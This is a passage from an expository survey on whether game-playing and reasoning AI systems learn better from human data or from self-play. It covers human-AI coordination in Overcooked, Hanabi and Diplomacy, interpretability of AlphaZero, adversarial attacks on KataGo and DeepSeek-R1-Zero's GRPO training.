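Most later work on the full game of StarCraft II has also used human replays. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used 43 hours of imitation learning, then further training on 1,500 games by strong players, before starting its own league. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) set up a benchmark for learning from a fixed collection of nearly five million human games. No program appears to have reached Grandmaster level in the full game without replays.

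The best recent evidence that a program can learn a real-time strategy game without human replays comes from Generals.io, which is much simpler than StarCraft II but also has hidden information and requires long-term planning. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, based their program's rewards only on wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Their simulator runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor, so the program could try many things that didn't work. StarCraft II takes far more computing to simulate. Each agent in AlphaStar's league needed 16,000 matches running at once, on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each.

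## Playing with people: conventions that self-play does not find

In backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and Stratego, whatever one side wins, the other loses, so unfamiliar play by a self-taught program hurts only its opponents. In a game with partners, it can hurt the whole team.

### Why self-play is safe against a single opponent

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't lower the average result of a player who sticks to it. If the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore can't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option with equal probability breaks even against everyone. Some games have several equilibria, but a strategy from any of them guarantees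 the same minimum average result, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

When the players share a reward, self-play no longer guarantees that a human's mistakes won't lower the program's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program would score 3 points against the best reply, and a human mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative one, the program plays for a result worth 8 points, but its human partner's mistake leaves them with 1, the lowest score in the game.

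Partners can fail even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep to the left or the right. Both score 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they don't:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two drivers each score 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. If a self-play program happens to start by keeping left 51% of the time, keeping left earns 0.51 on average and keeping right earns 0.49, so training pushes the program towards always keeping left. A second run that starts at 49% ends up always keeping right. Each program scores 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 with each other. More training can't help, because the rules of the game contain no information about which side people use. Game theorists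 call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and in this case a few minutes of watching traffic would solve it.

### Overcooked: good with copies, worse with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Every delivery earns both players 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including a narrow ring where cooks walking in opposite directions block each other.

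The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used separate halves of the data to train two imitation models. One became the training partner for a reinforcement-learning agent, and the other stood in for a person during tests. Other agents learned by self-play or by population-based training, in which several agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. These agents did very well with partners trained the same way, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even the plain imitation model. The agent trained with the first imitation model did much better with the stand-in.

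The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the self-taught agents, which the stand-in could not do. In the ring, for instance, a self-taught agent usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until they gave way. In another kitchen it used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while its partner filled the other.

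*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the play of models trained to imitate people with the original recordings of human play, and shows that the models covered only part of the range of human behaviour. Tests with real people are therefore much better evidence than tests with models of them.

Human data may also have helped for a reason unrelated to human conventions. An imitation model acts more randomly than a self-taught agent, so a learner paired with the imitation model meets more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training should also have provided variety but had not helped. They accepted, however, that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training one agent on many different kitchens.

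### Hanabi and other-play

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to build five coloured stacks of cards in numerical order, with a maximum score of 25 points. They see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can use a turn to give a hint about the colour or number of the partner's cards. Experienced partners read extra meaning into these hints. Agents trained by self-play also develop conventions like this, but the conventions differ from one training run to the next.

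In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random starts for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

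Their remedy, other-play, uses the fact that swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged. In every training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so the two can't agree that a particular colour means "discard". Training maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

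In one example game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two independently trained players match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play shuffles the labels of those nine levers during training, so players can't learn to agree on one of them. The tenth stays recognisable because its value is different, so other-play learns to pull it and scores 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

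In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also tested an extra training task, in which the agent predicted which of its own cards it could play or discard:

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

These differences barely appear in an agent's scores with copies of itself. The prediction task alone improved cooperation slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it made agents more likely to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

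Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with versions of itself from other random starts, so cooperating well across training runs did not guarantee cooperating well with people. Without human data, other-play roughly matched a hand-written program designed for human partners, which had averaged about 15 points in an earlier experiment with different players.

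Other-play would not help in the driving game, though. Left and right are interchangeable there, so after random relabelling every strategy scores 0.5. The method can steer an agent towards options that need no convention, such as the tenth lever, but it can't identify which convention people already follow.

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training agents in levels, where each agent learns to respond to the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but it became competitive when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead has the program learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond swapping labels.

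### Diplomacy: the equilibrium depends on the starting point

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the support works only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to communicate through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average 14.3%.

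In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA from random weights, using self-play and search. They first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. Opponents trained to exploit it still won about 86% of their games, so its play was superhuman but far from an exact equilibrium.

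The seven-player version of DORA had a different problem. The researchers placed one agent at a time among six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games. The human-started agent began with such networks and then used DORA's basic training method.

| Average score of one agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
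|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA could beat the weaker imitators, but it scored below average among stronger agents based on human play. Those stronger agents also did badly when placed one at a time among six DORAs, with SearchBot scoring 1.1% and the human-started agent 3.2%. A second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start, scored 7.5% or 3.2% against the first, depending on which was outnumbered. Similarly, each of the two driving programs did well only with others like itself.

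The human-started agent learned to beat SearchBot easily but remained incompatible with DORA. Human games thus influenced both the agent's initial skill and which equilibrium training reached. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers also kept the human-started agent's move-proposal network fixed during training.

### Human-regularised search

Jacob and colleagues developed a way to search for better moves while staying close to human ones. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start with τ, a policy trained to imitate people, and choose a new policy π to maximise

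Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, and the second term is a penalty for departing from human play. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule chooses each action with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, but the second is better, with Q = 1 against Q = 0 for the first. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27, so the policy chooses the second action 0.27/1.17, or 23%, of the time. At λ = 0.2, the second action's weight is 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and the policy chooses it 94% of the time. A very large λ reproduces human play, while a λ close to zero selects the action with the highest reward.

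If 90% of drivers keep left in the driving game, keeping left is worth 0.9 and keeping right 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the formula makes the program keep left 99.8% of the time, which is more consistent than the drivers themselves.

In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do, so the program has to work out everyone's policy together:

1. A network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
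2. The program gives each player a policy that balances reward against closeness to τ, then samples a set of orders for everyone.
3. It uses the outcomes to update the average value of each option and repeats the calculation.

AlphaStar's penalty for leaving human play was similar, but its main purpose was to help exploration during training.

### Predicting people better by looking ahead

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used AlphaZero-style tree search but took the priors and position values from networks trained on human games. Ordinary tree search already acts similarly to the penalty because it favours moves with high priors, and a larger c_puct strengthens this effect.

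Searching with fifty simulations per move improved predictions of human moves. In chess, accuracy on players rated 1900–1999 rose from 53.2% for Maia, an engine trained to imitate people, to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy on professional moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but well above the standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points. With the settings that predicted best, the search also won more than 85% of games against the same network without search.

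Too much emphasis on reward undid the improvement. At the lowest c_puct tested, prediction accuracy fell to 52.4% in chess and 57.1% in Go, lower than the networks achieved alone. A little lookahead probably improves predictions of human moves because strong players look ahead too. The researchers measured strength only against the imitation networks, so the results show that human-like programs can become stronger, but not that they can match AlphaZero.

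In Diplomacy, search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

### Diplodocus and Cicero against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts this search inside the self-play training loop. To model players who differ in how closely they follow typical human play, its program, Diplodocus, draws each player's λ from a range of values. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, an extra percentage point of expected score multiplies an action's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains the program. Human data affects its choices mainly through its predictions of the other six players' moves.

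The researchers tested several agents with the same network design in a mixed pool of bots. DORA averaged 13%, and a version that started from human-trained networks averaged 15%, with standard errors of about one point each. The average rose to 20% when the human-started version kept using its original move proposals in training games, without the learned changes. Two versions of Diplodocus, whose training kept them close to human play throughout, averaged 28% and 29%. As in AlphaStar, human data helped far more when training kept using it than when it provided only a starting point. Diplodocus also searched differently during games, but DORA and the human-started version still did much worse than Diplodocus when all the agents used the same search.

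Each of the tournament's 200 games had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. One of the agents, BRBot, had learned to play well against an imitation model. The same method had worked in Overcooked.

| Agent | Games | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
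| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA, trained without human data, scored close to the 14.3% average, so it played about as well as an ordinary participant. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three chose a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

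Human data is harder to replace in games where players talk, because self-play from scratch would almost certainly not produce English. Meta's Cicero, published in Science in 2022, plays Diplomacy by combining human-regularised search with a language model trained on web text and on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

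### Varied partners in place of human data

A rival approach tries to prepare an agent for people by training it with many artificial partners. In fictitious co-play, developers train several agents separately by self-play and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies, which stay fixed. The fully trained copies have different conventions, and the early ones stand in for beginners. Strouse and colleagues introduced the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) and reported that their agent scored higher with people in Overcooked than one trained with a model of human play.

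Population-based training may have failed in the same game because its agents learned together and copies of the best replaced the worst, so they could end up sharing conventions. Partners that train separately are more likely to keep different ones.

Later methods deliberately made the partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports results for one of these methods, CoMeDi, in the ring-shaped kitchen. The CoMeDi agent was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found, in a test with 40 people, that training with varied, imperfect partners helped, but agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

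In 2025, Jha and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained a single self-play agent across many automatically generated kitchens, and it cooperated well with people it had never met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether varied surroundings are enough. They used a simple task with two goals, in which both agents must stand on the same one, a coordination game much like the one with the drivers. The agent trained by Jha's method could handle new goal positions, but it had still developed its own conventions through self-play. When its partner was also unfamiliar, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners and positions.

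Zhang and colleagues' method, CECP, trains six partners across many kitchens, then trains a new agent with those partners and their earlier versions. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does next. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than five other agents, including ones that used fictitious co-play and Jha's method. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptable.

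The agent adjusted to its partner's ability. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, because the partner was likely to add another. With a less trained partner, it used the onion to complete the soup in the other pot. A simple classifier could detect the partner's level of training from the agent's internal state, and its estimates for human partners loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

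None of the six agents in this test had trained on human data, so the result doesn't show whether adding some would have improved CECP. Overcooked is also a forgiving test of the approach, because cooks can watch each other throughout the game and a collision delays them by only a few steps. Bakhtin and colleagues objected in 2022 that methods without human data had not proved competitive with people in large cooperative games, and these newer experiments don't include such a game.

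## What people can understand of self-taught game players

Go players already had names for much of what AlphaGo Zero taught itself without seeing a human game. In its training games, Silver and colleagues found five joseki, the corner sequences that professionals study. After ten hours of training, its most common corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player settles inside a corner the opponent has claimed. Professionals also play this invasion, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that nobody had known.

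The rest of AlphaGo Zero's play developed in a fairly familiar order. In its first few hours of training, it captured stones greedily. By 19 hours it had learned to keep groups of stones alive and surround territory, and by 70 hours its games contained several battles at once.

Human beginners learn ladders, the diagonal chases across a Go board, early on. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised its developers, and ELF OpenGo had the same trouble. This is probably because a ladder can last for dozens of moves and depend on a single stone at the far side of the board. A person can trace the diagonal by eye because almost every move is forced, but the program had to learn from results that came only at the end of a long line of play.

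Programs that learn from human games can also surprise experts. The most famous surprise in computer Go, move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, came from a version of AlphaGo that had started by imitating people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the move took both Lee and the commentators completely by surprise. That version also used self-play and search, which were enough to take it beyond the moves it had copied.

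### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero's network

Studying a program's games shows what it plays, but not what its network computes. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the network itself with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, fitted to predict something that people already have a name for. The researchers built their probes as follows:

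1. They took positions from 100,000 human games and used a program to compute the value of a concept, such as king safety, in each one. Most of the broad concepts came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8. The researchers added 116 narrower ones, such as whether a piece is pinned.
2. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 main layers produced.
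3. For each layer, they chose weights that brought the weighted sum as close as possible to the concept's value. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that the probe could not work out a complicated concept by itself.
4. They tested the probe on new positions, then repeated the process for versions of the network saved throughout training.

For concepts with a range of values, the test score was

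r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. Suppose the true values in four positions are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. Its squared errors add up to 2, while always guessing the average would give 8, so r² is 0.75. Perfect predictions would score 1.

AlphaZero was never trained on Stockfish's evaluations, yet from the tenth layer of its network onwards, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network computes at least one move ahead even without tree search. Probes for several concepts involving pawns failed.

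McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from the human concepts, which showed roughly when each one started to matter:

| Training steps, out of one million | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The value of the pieces came to dominate the evaluation |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and the mobility of pieces began to count |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network quickly adopted standard opening moves |
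| About 128,000 | Its piece values settled close to those that beginners learn |

Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions by watching games between successive versions. He thought the version at 16,000 steps lost because it evaluated material poorly. He saw the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps in king safety, and thought that by 128,000 steps the program was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

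A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The network might compute something that usually accompanies the concept. To check, researchers would have to change the concept and leave everything else alone, which is often impossible in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a simple weighted sum can't detect.

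Disagreements between a probe and Stockfish are also easy to mistake for new ideas about chess. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, and in every one White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because its search plays them out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. The difference came from how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search.

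AlphaZero's openings did not follow human history. The researchers measured the variety of first moves in bits, which can be converted into a number of equally popular moves. In recorded games from before 1800, the variety equals about 1.3 such moves, because almost everyone advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 3.7. AlphaZero went the other way, from all 20 legal moves to about seven or eight. (Only 135 of the early games survive in the database, and AlphaZero's training deliberately kept some weak moves in use.)

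Separate training runs also settled on different openings. Against the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, two runs chose the Berlin Defence, which people had long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik took it up. Two others preferred the traditional reply. Such differences between runs ruined cooperation in Hanabi, but they did not weaken play in chess because the two replies are about equally good.

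### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people might not have, then tested whether strong players could learn them.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied

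v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and a rejected one. The weights act as a score for some quality that the better plan has more of, such as control of space. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

Many of these candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate, and kept the candidate only if the training helped that version find the right moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

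The second filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. It compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games, but the network was trained on only one of those two kinds of games. An idea could seem rare in that comparison even if grandmasters already know it.

Four of them took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, without saying whose they are, and these correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

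| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, waited for a pawn to drive the bishop away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had wanted to use immediately. The seemingly wasted moves drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's position enough for White to sacrifice a queen several moves later. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Another concept was harder to learn. One grandmaster found the right move in one of its puzzles before studying the concept, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because the opponent could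 hold on to extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to space.

If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance would produce an overall change this large only about one time in 40. But the difficulty varied, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The researchers also had no comparison group for the grandmasters, though they did check that the weaker network learned more from the chosen positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

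### How often engines choose the human move

A player can understand an engine's idea and still be unlikely to play it, so similarity to human play needs a separate test. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess engines chose the move that a person had played. They used about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, on the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525.

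For comparison, they built Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design. Each trained on 12 million human games from a single rating band, and chose its moves without search. The self-taught engine was Leela Chess Zero, in versions saved at different stages of its training, which have ratings on Leela's own scale. The table gives the highest match rate that each version reached in any band:

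| Engine | Highest match rate | Rating band where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 (weakest version tested) | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 (strongest version tested) | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
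| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

Each Maia network predicted human moves best for players near the level it had trained on. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the players' level. Its 2700 version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A half-trained self-taught engine may therefore lose as often as a weak human player, but it makes different mistakes. Maia predicted even serious human blunders better than Leela did.

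The strongest Leela chose the same move as human players more often than Stockfish did, even though human experts had written the rules Stockfish then used to evaluate positions. Leela also agreed with the 1900-level Maia in 63% of positions, compared with 46% for Stockfish at depth 15. Leela's and Maia's networks have similar designs, which may explain part of that agreement.

Adding a small tree search lowered Maia's accuracy by five to ten percentage points, but Jacob and colleagues later improved it slightly with a search that stayed closer to human play. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats the original Maia as the best existing predictor of human moves, and claims a 25% improvement over it. It also points out that Maia doesn't explicitly represent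 how players think. Maia's network is no easier to interpret than Leela's, even though its moves are more familiar to people.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said that he had begun to wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for signs that professionals had changed their play. They used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by taking 100 and subtracting the percentage points by which the move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional's move scored 97.

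The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones scored, on average, about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, although the other moves had improved by 0.60.

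Professionals could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising computer moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues left out the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed a similar improvement. Play also got better between moves 21 and 50, where memory alone could hardly help, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players seem to have learned general lessons from the programs, as backgammon experts had from TD-Gammon, without any explanation of how the networks reached their decisions.

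The study used KataGo as the judge, so a player who copied its choices would score better even where those choices were wrong. The timing also can't show whether learning without human games made the programs better teachers, because the AlphaGo that beat Lee had learned from human games and self-taught programs followed soon afterwards.

### Weak play that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo's preferences are sometimes badly wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders, though the adversary did not play Go well itself. Its most reliable method was to get KataGo to misjudge a large group of stones that formed a ring. The same method beat other superhuman Go programs with no further training, and human experts could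 understand it well enough to win consistently without a computer's help. Self-play had made KataGo much stronger than any person, but its play was still far from an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent could exploit.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of three defences. One defended program resisted the original adversary, but the researchers then retrained the adversary with only 8% of the computing the defence had needed, and it won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

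KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups probably doesn't come mainly from the lack of human games in its training. Competent players rarely create such positions against each other, so records of their games would contain few examples. AlphaStar used human replays throughout its training, and agents trained to exploit it still found ways to beat it. People avoid the trap because they can count how many moves a group has left before capture, whatever the group's shape. Training KataGo's network on human games and attacking it in the same way would be a more direct test.

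The narrow range of positions in self-play explains more of KataGo's weakness. KataGo practised against opponents that played much as it did and had no reason to build large rings. This doesn't seem to be the whole problem, though, because the version trained against the attack learned to handle the examples it had met but not the general rule for counting a group's remaining moves.

KataGo's convolutional design can't be the only reason it missed the rule. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, which could cause errors when a group loops back on itself. But when researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, newly trained adversaries beat that version too. The explanation that best fits the evidence is a narrow range of practice positions combined with networks that learn examples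 more readily than rules.

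## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: checked answers in place of written-out reasoning

Developers usually taught language models to reason in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good responses, which for mathematics were step-by-step solutions. The second was reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the reasoning that led to the answer.

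DeepSeek's researchers describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which they posted in January and expanded a year later. Like AlphaGo Zero's developers, they argue that imitating people limits performance. More specifically, they say that the solutions people write down often leave out the checking and rethinking that produced them.

### From a question to a weight update

Training repeated four steps:

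1. A program put a question into a fixed template, which asked for the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.
2. The model wrote 16 separate responses. It chose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differed.
3. A program gave each response an accuracy reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a format reward for using the markers. The two rewards had equal weight.
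4. Training compared each response with the other 15, then made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If r_i is the total reward for response i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose all 16 responses follow the format and four have the right answer. The format reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. The average accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these values:

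| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 responses fail or all 16 succeed, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

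The model therefore has to solve a question occasionally before it can improve on it. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.99^16). If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it would need about 60,000 groups on average to find one correct answer. AlphaStar's developers solved the same exploration problem with human replays. R1-Zero could start learning because its base model had already learned from human text.

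### The full objective

Training adjusts the model to maximise the average, over questions q, of

(1/16) Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i ]

where ρ_i = π(o_i|q) / π_old(o_i|q) is the probability the model now gives response o_i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. The two can differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and then trained on them in 16 batches of 512. By the last batch, the weights had already changed 15 times.

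The clip function limits how much the model can gain from any one response. If ε were 0.2, raising the probability of a correct response by more than 20% would bring no further benefit. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, in the first reinforcement-learning stage of the later DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found that lower values discarded the training signal from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

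The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref:

D_i = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

If the model gives an output twice the probability that the reference does, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty is only about 0.0002. It also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. AlphaStar's penalty kept the program close to human play throughout training, but R1-Zero's only discouraged sudden changes.

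*DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already introduced GRPO, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek had also used it for its V2 and V3 models. In *DeepSeekMath*, however, the questions came from a supervised fine-tuning set and a learned reward model scored the responses. R1-Zero was new in that it started from a base model and used rules for the reward.

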